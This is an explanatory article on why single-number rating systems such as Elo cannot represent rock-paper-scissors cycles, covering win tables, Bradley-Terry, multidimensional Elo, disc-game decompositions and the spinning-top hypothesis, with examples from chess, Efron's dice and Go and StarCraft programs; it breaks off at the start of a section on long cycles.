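# Rock-paper-scissors cycles in games and the limits of single-number ratings

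## Win tables, ratings and cycles

A rating system gives each competitor in a game a number, which is used to rank competitors and predict their results. The best known is the Elo system, designed for chess around 1960 by Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and versions of it now rank basketball teams, national football teams, video-game players and the language models behind chatbots. An Elo prediction uses only the difference between two ratings. If Anna is rated above Ben, and Ben above Carla, the system must make Anna the favourite against Carla. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule because rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. Such cycles also occur among players of real games, and single-number ratings cannot reproduce them.

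In 1961, Elo asked for "as close an estimate as possible of the current playing strength" of each player (quoted in Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023, *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*). In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), he compared this task to weighing an object or taking a temperature. He held that a rating system should at least rank players, and should also estimate how much stronger one player is than another, even when the two have never met. His model assumes that a player's performances follow a bell curve around an average. The model does not let that average vary with the opponent, which it would have to do to produce a cycle.

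### Win tables and strategies

A win table gives, for every pair of players, the probability that the first beats the second. Research papers usually call it a payoff matrix. Here is one for three chess players, in which each row shows how the player named on the left fares against the others:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | – | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Ben | 0.24 | – | 0.76 |
| Carla | 0.09 | 0.24 | – |

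Anna beats Ben in 76 of 100 games and Ben wins the other 24, so their two cells in the win table, 0.76 and 0.24, add up to 1. A draw usually counts as half a win for each side. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

The "players" in such a table need not be people. They can be strategies, where a strategy is a complete rule for playing a game: it settles what to do in every situation that can arise. A trained program with fixed settings counts as one strategy. A person, who learns and tires, is only roughly one. In rock-paper-scissors the three simplest strategies are always to play rock, always paper and always scissors, and their win table contains no uncertainty at all:

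| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A player who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices and plays paper. A mixed strategy avoids this by choosing moves at random with set probabilities, but some mixtures can still be exploited. If an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and draws a quarter of them. Counting a draw as half a win, that is an average score of 0.625. If the opponent instead plays each move a third of the time, every reply wins a third of the rounds, draws a third and loses a third, for an average of 0.5.

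If both players use this even mixture, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and rock-paper-scissors has no other. To see why, suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, a player's wins minus losses per game are then r − s with paper, s − p with rock and p − r with scissors. These three quantities add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. Any uneven mixture therefore has a reply that beats it on average.

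An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score, but it may not get the best score possible against a particular opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the even mixture averages 0.5, while paper would score 1.

### The Elo formula

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the Elo prediction in its now usual form. If d is Anna's rating minus Ben's, then

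chance that Anna beats Ben = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the formula gives 1/1.316, or 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, it gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. Ratings of 1700 for Anna, 1500 for Ben and 1300 for Carla therefore produce the whole chess table above. Ratings of 2700, 2500 and 2300 would produce the same table, because the formula uses only the gaps. Elo openly acknowledged that he kept the chess world's existing 200-point classes and four-digit numbers because players were used to them.

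The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A player with a 0.91 chance of winning has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player with a 0.76 chance has odds of about 3.2 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so an even match has log-odds of zero. In the Elo system, the base-ten log-odds equal the rating gap divided by 400, so they are 0.5 for a 200-point gap and 1 for a 400-point gap. Because rating gaps add, the log-odds of Anna against Carla must equal those of Anna against Ben plus those of Ben against Carla, but a real win table may not follow this rule.

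Elo based his own conversion table on the bell curve instead of this formula. The two agree closely over ordinary gaps. Both give 0.76 for a 200-point gap, and for a 400-point gap the table gives 0.92 and the formula 0.91. The current rules of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), include the same table.

Ratings change as results come in. The rule is

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − predicted score),

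where K sets how fast a rating moves. Elo put its practical range at 10 to 32. FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers and for most juniors, 20 for other players who have stayed below 2400, and 10 for those who have once reached 2400. Suppose Ben, at 1500, beats Anna, at 1700, and K is 20 for both. The formula predicted 0.24 for Ben, who scored 1, so Ben gains 20 × 0.76, about 15 points, and Anna loses as many. Had Anna won, as expected, only about 5 points would have changed hands. A surprise moves the ratings a good deal and an expected result hardly at all, so over many games the predictions drift towards each player's actual record.

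The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for all kinds of paired comparisons, has the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning but calculates the ratings differently. Elo updates ratings after each game, so the order of games matters and recent games weigh more. A Bradley-Terry fit uses the whole record at once and finds the ratings that make those results most probable. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe Bradley-Terry as the batch form of logistic regression and Elo as the running form. The batch form settles on fixed ratings by assuming that players' strengths don't change, while the running form can follow a player who improves but never settles.

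That assumption suits a computer program better than a chess player, which is one reason a leaderboard for language models made the switch. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) first computed Elo ratings from the votes of visitors, who compare the answers of two anonymous models and pick the better one. The ratings proved unstable, and as Arena explains, the organisers averaged them over 1,000 reshufflings of the games before changing to Bradley-Terry. The scores still look like chess ratings. In the table for 16–22 November 2026, which IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced, the first model had 1527 points and the tenth 1501. By the Elo formula, a 26-point gap means voters should prefer the first to the tenth about 54 times in 100. The organisers have since published their code as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, with worked examples for professional basketball and for tournaments of the video game Super Smash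 Bros.

### Transitive tables and cycles

A win table is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. "Usually" means more than half the time. The chess table above is transitive, and so is every table the Elo formula can generate, because a player rated above B is also rated above everyone rated below B. A cycle is a chain of players in which each usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Rock, scissors and paper form a cycle of three. No single-number ratings can predict all three results correctly, because rock would need a higher rating than scissors, scissors a higher one than paper, and paper a higher one than rock.

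In an Elo system with K set to 20, rock, paper and scissors each start at 1500. When rock beats scissors, rock rises to 1510 and scissors falls to 1490. Scissors then beats paper, which brings scissors back to about 1500 and drops paper to about 1490. Finally, paper beats rock, and all three end within a point of 1500.

More games would not improve Elo's predictions for rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that fitted Elo ratings stop changing exactly when each player's predicted total score equals the actual total. If rock, paper and scissors each play the other two once, each wins once and loses once, for a total of 1. With equal ratings, each one's predicted total is 0.5 plus 0.5, also 1. Unequal ratings cannot satisfy the condition, because the highest-rated choice would have a predicted total above 1. All three therefore receive the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance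 of winning for each side in every match, even though the results are certain.

The ratings are correct as averages, so their failure is easy to miss. A game in which every match is a coin toss would produce the same three equal ratings. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell a game of pure luck from one in which knowing the opponent's choice guarantees a win.

Balduzzi and colleagues also show a milder version among programs that play the board game Go. They fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning; another used a policy network, which proposes moves. The three results that matter were these:

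| Match | Actual win rate of the first | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The three programs form a cycle, and their Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Anyone using the ratings to choose a program to play against Zen would have accepted the value version, which lost most of its games to Zen.

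Among human players it is tempting to put a cycle down to nerves, or to one player's dislike of another's style. Cycles need nothing of the kind. Poddiakov (2018), in *Intransitive Machines*, describes a set of four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron designed, with these faces:

- Blue: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- Yellow: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- Red: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- Green: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

The higher roll wins. Blue beats yellow whenever it rolls a 4, which happens two times in three. Yellow beats red whenever red rolls a 2, also two times in three. Red beats green if it rolls a 6 (one in three), or if it rolls a 2 while green rolls a 1 (one in three), for a total of two in three. Green beats blue if it rolls a 5 (one in two), or if it rolls a 1 while blue rolls a 0 (one in six), which also totals two in three. Each die beats the next and the last beats the first, so the player who chooses second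 can always pick a better die. A long tournament among the four would leave their Elo ratings within about 20 points of one another, and the predicted win rate would be close to 50% for every pairing.

Cycles can arise without chance too. Poddiakov also describes three shafts, each with three places along its length: one holds a large gear, one holds a small gear, and one is empty. The order of the three differs from shaft to shaft. When any two shafts are side by side, the small gear of one meshes with the large gear of the other, so the first turns faster. The geometry determines which shaft is faster, so A always turns faster than B, B faster than C, and C faster than A.

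However, the three shafts jam when they are all connected. A cycle describes results between pairs, and it can disappear when all the competitors play at once. If all four of Efron's dice are rolled together, red and green each have the highest number one time in three, blue two times in nine, and yellow one time in nine. Yellow comes last in that contest, although it beats red two times in three when only those two dice are rolled.

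## When one number can summarise a table of results

People use the order of a list of ratings to rank players and the gaps between ratings to predict each result. The ranking can be right for every pair only if the win table is transitive. The predictions can be right for every pair only if the table is additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Every additive table is transitive, but many transitive tables are not additive.

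If the better player wins 60% of the time, however large the difference in skill, three players A, B and C, listed from best to worst, have a clear ranking. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to natural log-odds of 0.405, where one unit is about 174 Elo points. If A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C added up, A would have log-odds of 0.81 against C and win 69% of their games, rather than 60%. When all three play one another equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict 57% for A against B and for B against C, and 63% for A against C. These ratings put the players in the right order, but each prediction is about three percentage points off.

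### The condition for exact predictions

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a set of ratings can reproduce a win table exactly if, and only if, every three players satisfy

log-odds(A against B) + log-odds(B against C) + log-odds(C against A) = 0.

In other words, the three odds multiply to 1. For Anna, Ben and Carla in the chess table, the odds going round the triangle are about 3.16, 3.16 and 0.1, and their product is 1. In the 60% game they are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.67, and the product is 1.5.

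Checking triangles is enough, even in a table with thousands of players. Any player C can be the zero point, with everyone else's rating equal to their log-odds against C. For any two other players A and B, the condition on the triangle A, B, C then means that the log-odds of A against B equal A's rating minus B's, so the ratings reproduce the whole table.

Strong transitivity lies between the two properties. A win table is strongly transitive if a higher-ranked player does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Ordinary transitivity requires only that the higher-ranked player usually beats the lower-ranked one. The 60% game is strongly transitive but not additive. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that if all pairs play equally often, Elo ends up ordering players by their average win rate. That order is correct in a strongly transitive table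 but may be wrong in one that is only transitive.

### A transitive table that Elo misorders

Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player tables in which this goes wrong. Here is one of them:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.01 | – | 0.46 |

Player 1 usually beats both others, and player 2 nearly always beats player 3. The table contains no cycle, and its only possible ranking is 1, 2, 3. But player 2 does far better than player 1 against player 3, so the table is not strongly transitive. After a long round robin, Elo gives the three players ratings of about 1527, 1615 and 1358. It ranks player 2 first and predicts player 1 will win only about three games in eight against player 2.

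This happens because fitted Elo ratings make each player's predicted total score equal their actual total. If we also give each player half a point for a game against themselves, the predicted total is the same increasing function of rating for everyone, so the player with the higher total must have the higher rating. Player 2 has 1.44 points and player 1 has 1.10, so Elo rates player 2 higher. If player 2 always beat player 3, Elo would misorder the top two whenever player 1's win rate against each of players 2 and 3 was below two thirds.

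Elo's order correctly shows who scores most against this field. Player 2 would win a tournament among these three, and many competitions are decided on total points. But the order wrongly predicts who would win a match between the top two, and readers can't tell from the ratings alone that the top scorer would lose that match.

### Splitting a table into ratings and a remainder

To find how much of a non-additive table ratings can explain, Balduzzi and colleagues use a method from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that treats the advantages between players as flows along the lines of a network. They convert every win rate to log-odds, then give each player a rating equal to the average of their log-odds against all players, counting zero for a match against themselves. Subtracting the difference between each pair's ratings from that pair's log-odds leaves the cyclic part,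 in which each player's advantages over some opponents exactly cancel their disadvantages against others.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 90% and C beats A 60%. The log-odds are 0.85, 2.20 and 0.41. The ratings are then:

- A: (0.85 − 0.41) / 3 = 0.15
- B: (2.20 − 0.85) / 3 = 0.45
- C: (0.41 − 2.20) / 3 = −0.60

Subtracting the rating gaps leaves the same amount, 1.15, on every side of the triangle (with differences of 0.01 from rounding):

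| Match | Win rate of the first | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| B against C | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| C against A | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The ratings alone would wrongly make B the favourite against A and A the favourite against C. Adding 1.15 corrects both predictions.

These averages differ slightly from Elo ratings. On a scale centred on 1500, they put A, B and C at 1526, 1578 and 1396, while Elo fitted to a round robin gives about 1524, 1548 and 1428. They differ because a 90% win rate counts for much more in log-odds than in points scored. If the table is additive, the two methods give the same ratings.

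The cyclic part is a single number for three players, but the count grows quickly with more players. Among n players there are n(n − 1)/2 pairings. Ratings can account for n − 1 independent quantities, and the cyclic part accounts for the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*). With 100 players, ratings account for 99 quantities out of 4,950, so they can only work well for a large pool if the game itself is very regular.

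The two parts are geometrically at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole table. The cyclic part's share of that total is a natural measure of how cyclic the table is. This share is 69% for the A, B, C table above and would be 100% for rock-paper-scissors.

The name "cyclic part" is misleading, because a table can have a large cyclic part and no cycle. In the table that Elo misorders, the ratings are 0.13, 1.46 and −1.60, and the cyclic part is 1.53 on each side of the triangle. That is a third of the total, and more than the 1.15 in the table that does contain a cycle. The cyclic part measures how far a table is from being additive. Whether a table contains a cycle depends on who usually beats whom.

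### Ratings that depend on the schedule

Hamilton and colleagues prove that if the win rates and the schedule stay fixed, and the schedule connects all the players, Elo's expected change is zero at exactly one set of ratings. They also prove that these ratings depend on the schedule unless the table is additive.

Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect every player. Take three players, A, B and C. If A plays B and B plays C, but A never meets C, Elo can match both results exactly, with A settling 147 points above B and B settling 382 above C. If instead C plays A and A plays B, but B never meets C, then C settles 70 points above A and about 218 above B (147 + 70, with rounding). C is rated above B even though B would beat C in nine games out of ten, because the two never play. With the right schedule, any of the three can finish on top.

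This can happen without a cycle. Tang and colleagues construct a strongly transitive table of five players, numbered by rank, in which only four pairings take place:

- Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games.
- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70%.
- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and player 5 in 99%, but neither match is on the schedule. Elo rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2 because player 3 easily beats player 5. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for the two ratings were far apart, so the usual error bars would have made the wrong order look reliable.

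### Why several skills can still make one number

Rating players on several skills can't account for a cycle if the skills are combined into one weighted sum, because differences between single numbers can't produce a cycle. Suppose a chess player's rating is half opening play and half endgame play. Someone with 6 for openings and 2 for endgames gets 4, and someone with 3 and 7 gets 5. The prediction depends only on the gap between 4 and 5. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this is true for any number of skills and any weights, as long as the weights are the same for everyone.

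What is missing is some way for one player's qualities to interact with the other's. The simplest version is the disc game, which Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, introduced as a basic example of cyclic play. Each player has two numbers, u and v, and

log-odds(i against j) = uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

One way to read this is to think of u as strength in attack and v as weakness in defence. My attack counts for more if your defence is weak, and yours counts for more if mine is. (The formula also allows negative values, for which this reading is only a loose one.)

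If we plot each player as a point, with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, each player usually beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise around the centre and usually loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced evenly around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The results are close to coin tosses when the points are near the centre, and become more certain as the points move outwards.

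Bertrand and colleagues found a rule for which disc games have cycles. If the centre lies inside a rubber band stretched around all the points, all the players can be arranged in a single cycle, and if it lies outside, the game is transitive. Points exactly on the edge need separate treatment. The rule also shows that interaction alone is not enough for a cycle. If every player's attack and weakness are both positive, all the points lie in one quarter of the plane, so the centre is outside the band and the player with the higher ratio of attack to weakness is always the favourite.

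### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, combines a rating with one or more disc games. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed it in 2018. In its smallest version each player has three numbers, a rating r and the pair u and v, and

log-odds(i against j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

This is enough to reproduce the table of A, B and C exactly. The ratings stay at 0.15, 0.45 and −0.60, while A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 1.15) and C at (−0.5, −1.15). For A against B, the disc term is 1 × 1.15 − 0 × (−0.5), or 1.15. It is also 1.15 for B against C and for C against A. Larger tables may need more pairs of numbers, and with enough of them mElo can fit any table whose win rates are all strictly between 0 and 1.

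The first real test was the set of eight Go programs described earlier. Here are mElo's predictions for the three that form a cycle, beside the actual results and Elo's:

| Match | Actual win rate of the first | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

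Unlike Elo, mElo has the right favourite in all three matches. Across the table of eight programs, the typical error falls from about 11 percentage points with Elo to about 5 with mElo. This shows that the extra numbers can describe a real cycle, but it is weak evidence that they can predict one, because the model has 24 numbers to fit 28 pairings and Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on the same results they had fitted it to.

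The cycle also depends on including Zen. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), which examined the same Go data, reports that when only AlphaGo versions are compared, they improve steadily and form no cycles. A developer who tested each new version only against older ones would have had no reason to doubt a single rating.

### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues break the whole table of log-odds into disc games, rather than fixing the ratings first and then describing what is left. A standard theorem of linear algebra guarantees that this is possible, with at most one disc game for every two players. They add that at most one of these disc games can be transitive. If the largest one is transitive, they call the whole game mainly transitive.

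When a disc game is transitive, it is always possible to choose the numbers so that every v is positive. Dividing u by v then gives a new quantity s, and the formula becomes

log-odds(i against j) = vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Bertrand and colleagues call s the player's strength and v their consistency. Strength alone determines who is the favourite, but consistency affects how reliably the favourite wins. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents more often and also loses to stronger ones more often. If everyone has a consistency of 1, the formula is Elo's.

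This is just what the misordered table needs. The following values reproduce it:

| | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 | 1.40 | 3.29 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

Player 1 is the strongest but very erratic, and gets nearly even results against everybody. Player 2 is a little weaker and much more dependable. Player 1's log-odds of beating player 2 are 0.10 × 3.29 × 0.61 = 0.20, or a 55% chance of winning. Elo ratings don't account for how erratic a player is, so player 1's modest score against player 3 counts as a lack of strength.

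In real tables, some match-ups are missing, and others have certain results, which make their log-odds infinite. Bertrand and colleagues handle both problems by fitting only the match-ups that took place and by comparing predicted probabilities with actual win rates rather than log-odds. They have also applied the method to records of human chess and StarCraft II games.

### Ratings that keep only the order

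Strength and consistency fix this example, but they do not work for every transitive table. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2024) gives transitive tables for which the largest transitive disc game gets some favourites wrong, and others for which mElo's ratings do. In one case, all the disc games are cyclic even though the table has no cycles. This happens because these methods fit the size of each advantage, and fitting a large advantage in one match can reverse the direction of a small one in another.

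Vadori and Savani therefore start with which player in each pair usually wins. They call a set of numbers an ordinal potential if, in every pair, the player with the higher number usually wins. Only the order of the numbers matters. A table without ties has such numbers exactly when it is transitive, which is almost a restatement of the definition. The more useful result is that Elo can find these numbers if one first compresses the win rates.

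Vadori and Savani's hyperbolic Elo compresses the winning margins before computing Elo ratings. Each result is written as wins minus losses per game, so that 55% becomes 0.10 and 99% becomes 0.98. Each margin x is then replaced with tanh(βx)/β, where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at 1 and β sets the strength of the compression. With β set to 10, the margins of 0.10 and 0.98 become 0.076 and 0.100, or win rates of 53.8% and 55%. In the misordered table, the total scores change from 1.10, 1.44 and 0.46 to about 1.08, 1.01 and 0.91. Elo follows the totals, so it now ranks the players 1, 2, 3. Reversing the compression afterwards returns the predictions to the original scale. Vadori and Savani prove that this method gives the correct order for any transitive table without ties if β is large enough.

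With strong compression, every win counts about the same, so a player's total is roughly the number of opponents they usually beat. That number ranks the players correctly if the table is transitive. But a 51% win rate then counts about as much as a 99% one, so the method needs accurate data. If the better player's true win rate is 55% and the two have met 100 times, the better player will have won less than half the games about one time in seven.

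For tables with cycles, Vadori and Savani train a neural network to find a transitive component and several cyclic ones, mainly emphasising predicting the right favourite. Players in the same cycle should get the same rating. They show this with 20 programs from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II. The top seven programs each have their own rating, twelve share one rating because they belong to one large cycle, and one program loses to all the others. An Elo list would have ranked the twelve without marking them as different from the rest.

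They then compared four methods on groups of 50 to 100 players from nine games, mostly programs. The figures are the percentage of match-ups in which each method had the right favourite:

| Game | Elo | mElo | Disc decomposition | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 93 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Go on a 4 × 4 board | 84 | 93 | 93 | 97 |
| AlphaStar | 86 | 92 | 92 | 95 |
| Kuhn poker | 81 | 91 | 92 | 96 |
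| Blotto (5 units, 3 fields) | 71 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Average of all nine | 84 | 94 | 95 | 97 |

Kuhn poker is a three-card version of poker, and in Blotto each player secretly divides a fixed number of units among several battlefields. Most of the improvement comes from allowing cycles in any form. The choice among the three methods that allow them matters much less, and the neural network is the slowest of the three.

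### Predicting match-ups that the model has not seen

More numbers will always fit a given table better, so the fairer test is to hide some of the results. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in each table, fitted several models to the rest, and measured the errors on the hidden part. They began with artificial tables, ranging from one that follows Elo's formula exactly to a purely cyclic disc game. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

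| Model | Elo table | Half and half | Disc game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0 | 19 | 28 |
| mElo, one disc game | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Disc decomposition, one disc game | 0 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Disc decomposition, two disc games | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |

Elo fits the results exactly when its assumption holds, but it is useless for the pure disc game. The disc decomposition can represent both cases, but it needs a second disc game to represent a mixture of the two.

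The mElo row is harder to interpret. Bertrand and colleagues built these tables from a rating plus one disc game, which is exactly the form mElo uses, so mElo could in principle have matched all of them. Its errors must come from the way they fitted it. The printed figures for mElo are also identical to those for a later method with only two numbers per player, which may be a mistake. These problems make the comparison poor evidence against mElo, though it is still good evidence against Elo on cyclic tables.

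Bertrand and colleagues repeated the test with win tables from real games, again mostly played by programs. On average, the disc decomposition predicted hidden match-ups better than mElo while using fewer numbers. Its advantage over Elo was largest for Blotto and Kuhn poker. Extra numbers made predictions worse for tables filled at random, as expected. Extra numbers also did not improve predictions for Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this.

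Few win tables have 80% of their entries filled in. In most real records, more than half of the pairs have never met, and each game yields only a win, a draw or a loss. Tang and colleagues tested rating methods under these conditions on eight records of games and votes. Each method had to predict every game from the ones before it.

They first checked whether the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes an additive table and fixed abilities, could have produced the records. They fitted ratings to a random half of the games, then tested whether those ratings improved a fresh fit to the other half, which they would not do if the model were true. The test found no improvement for the two records with the most games per competitor, so they used disc-game terms for those instead. In the end they rejected the model for all eight records. This does not mean that all eight contain cycles, since players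 who improve, or a table like the 60% game, would also violate the model's assumptions.

Even so, Elo and its close relatives made the best predictions for seven of the eight. The scores below are average prediction losses, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.693. TrueSkill is a relative of Elo that also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is, and the last column is a model made of several disc games:

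| Record | Games per competitor | Elo | TrueSkill | Disc games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Online chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 |

In the card game Hearthstone, the competitors are 27 types of deck. Elo is barely better than a coin toss there. The disc games improve on the coin toss by about two and a half times as much as Elo does, although their gain over Elo looks tiny.

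Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing each model's loss into two parts. A flexible model has less of the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, but more of the error that comes from estimating those settings from the games. With few games per player, the second part dominates. In their data, flexible models tended to do better only after about a thousand games per player. To check this, they generated two sets of games from the same AlphaStar and Blotto tables, one ten times larger than the other, and found that the amount of data largely determined how the methods compared. Chatbot Arena's votes on language models are an exception. Although the votes are plentiful, disc games did not improve on Elo, because even their best possible fit was hardly better than Elo's.

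*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) suggests that incorrect use could also explain mElo's poor results. In ordinary Elo, no single game can move a rating by more than K points. In mElo, the change in a player's u and v is proportional to the size of the opponent's u and v, so changes can compound. The *Guide* gives an example in which one player beats another 60% of the time and the learning rate is very high, at 0.9. While u and v are small, each win by the stronger player multiplies them by about 1.45 and each loss by about 0.55. Over many games, they shrink by an average of 1.6% per game. After 100 games they are about a fifth of their original size, and the predicted win rate is moving towards 50% instead of 60%.

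The *Guide* recommends scaling each update by the size of the players' numbers, to keep the steps within bounds, and starting from random values. If all players start with the same u and v, just as they all start with the same rating in ordinary Elo, the model can never learn more than one disc game, even if it is built to hold more. In a simulated cycle of three players, where each beat the next 80% of the time, the corrected method came close to the true win table after about 1,000 games.

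Three simulated players are weak evidence about tennis or chess, and the *Guide* presents its explanation as a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues used updates without the scaling, so the problem could have affected their results. But they started from random values and chose the learning rate that worked best, and the *Guide* notes that low learning rates can avoid the problem. A shortage of data remains the better-supported explanation. Nobody has yet run the corrected method on the same eight records, which would settle the question.

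Even with better updates, mElo's numbers would be harder to interpret than Elo's. Rotating all the players' points around the centre by the same angle changes every u and v but none of the predictions, so two quite different sets of numbers can fit the same results equally well. A chess federation can require a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, but a similar threshold for u or v would make no sense. The separate rating r is also less clear than it looks, because some of a player's general strength can end up in u and v. Balduzzi and colleagues intended a constraint to keep r apart from the cyclic part, but the *Guide* finds nothing in the update rule that does so.

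A rating model doesn't need to produce numbers that people can read if it only has to predict results. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022), for example, presents a method for finding the best players in fewer games by choosing which players should meet next. One version uses multidimensional Elo (mElo) to allow for cycles.

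## The spinning-top hypothesis about the shape of games

The cyclic part's share of a win table, such as the 69% worked out above, describes the whole table, so it does not show whether the cycles are among beginners, among experts or spread evenly across skill levels. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture all the strategies of a game as a solid body. A strategy's height in the body represents its skill, and the body's width at that height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. They suggest that for games people enjoy playing, the body looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, and they call a game with this shape a Game of Skill.

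The hypothesis starts from what keeps players interested. People want to improve with practice and begin beating those who practise less, so skill has to matter a good deal. They also want a choice of styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others, so two players of equal skill can have a lopsided record against each other. Czarnecki and colleagues suppose that style matters less as players get better, until results among the strongest depend mostly on skill. This makes the upper half of the spinning top a cone that narrows towards the strongest players. The lower half comes from strategies that try to lose. Few of them lose to everybody, just as few strategies beat everybody, so the shape narrows again towards the bottom.

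If this is right, a single rating is most trustworthy at the two ends of the scale and least so in the middle.

### Layers and Nash clustering

The simplest version of the idea is a layered game. Its strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in all the layers below. From the top down, the layers grow until the widest one and then shrink. Any cycle has to lie inside a single layer, because nobody in a lower layer ever beats anybody in a higher one. Here is an example with a champion who beats everyone, a rock-paper-scissors trio, and a novice who loses to everyone:

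| | Champion | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Novice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Real win tables are seldom this tidy, since a middling player will sometimes have the beating of one particular expert. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore sort strategies by Nash clustering, which works on any table. They find a Nash equilibrium of the whole table and put every strategy that it uses into the first cluster. Then they delete those strategies, find an equilibrium of what is left, and repeat until nothing remains. In the example this takes three rounds:

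1. With all five strategies present, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose the champion, since any other choice loses to it. The first cluster is the champion alone.
2. Among the other four, the novice loses to all the rest, so the equilibrium never uses it. The equilibrium is the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and the second cluster has three members.
3. The novice is the only strategy left and forms the third cluster.

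The clusters have sizes of 1, 3 and 1, so they form a very small spinning top. A cluster's place in the order represents skill, and its size represents the amount of cycling.

Outside layered games, a member of a lower cluster can beat a member of a higher one, and the order holds only between the clusters as teams. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a way to compare teams. Each team is represented by a mixture of its members, and the comparison is the average result when both mixtures are chosen optimally. By this measure, a higher cluster always at least breaks even against a lower one. This is because the higher cluster's mixture was an equilibrium of everything still in the table at that stage, including the lower clusters, so no member of a lower cluster can beat it on average.

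### The long-cycle theorem

A top with a wide middle should contain very long cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that such cycles exist in a large class of games. Their proof turns the players' early moves into a code.

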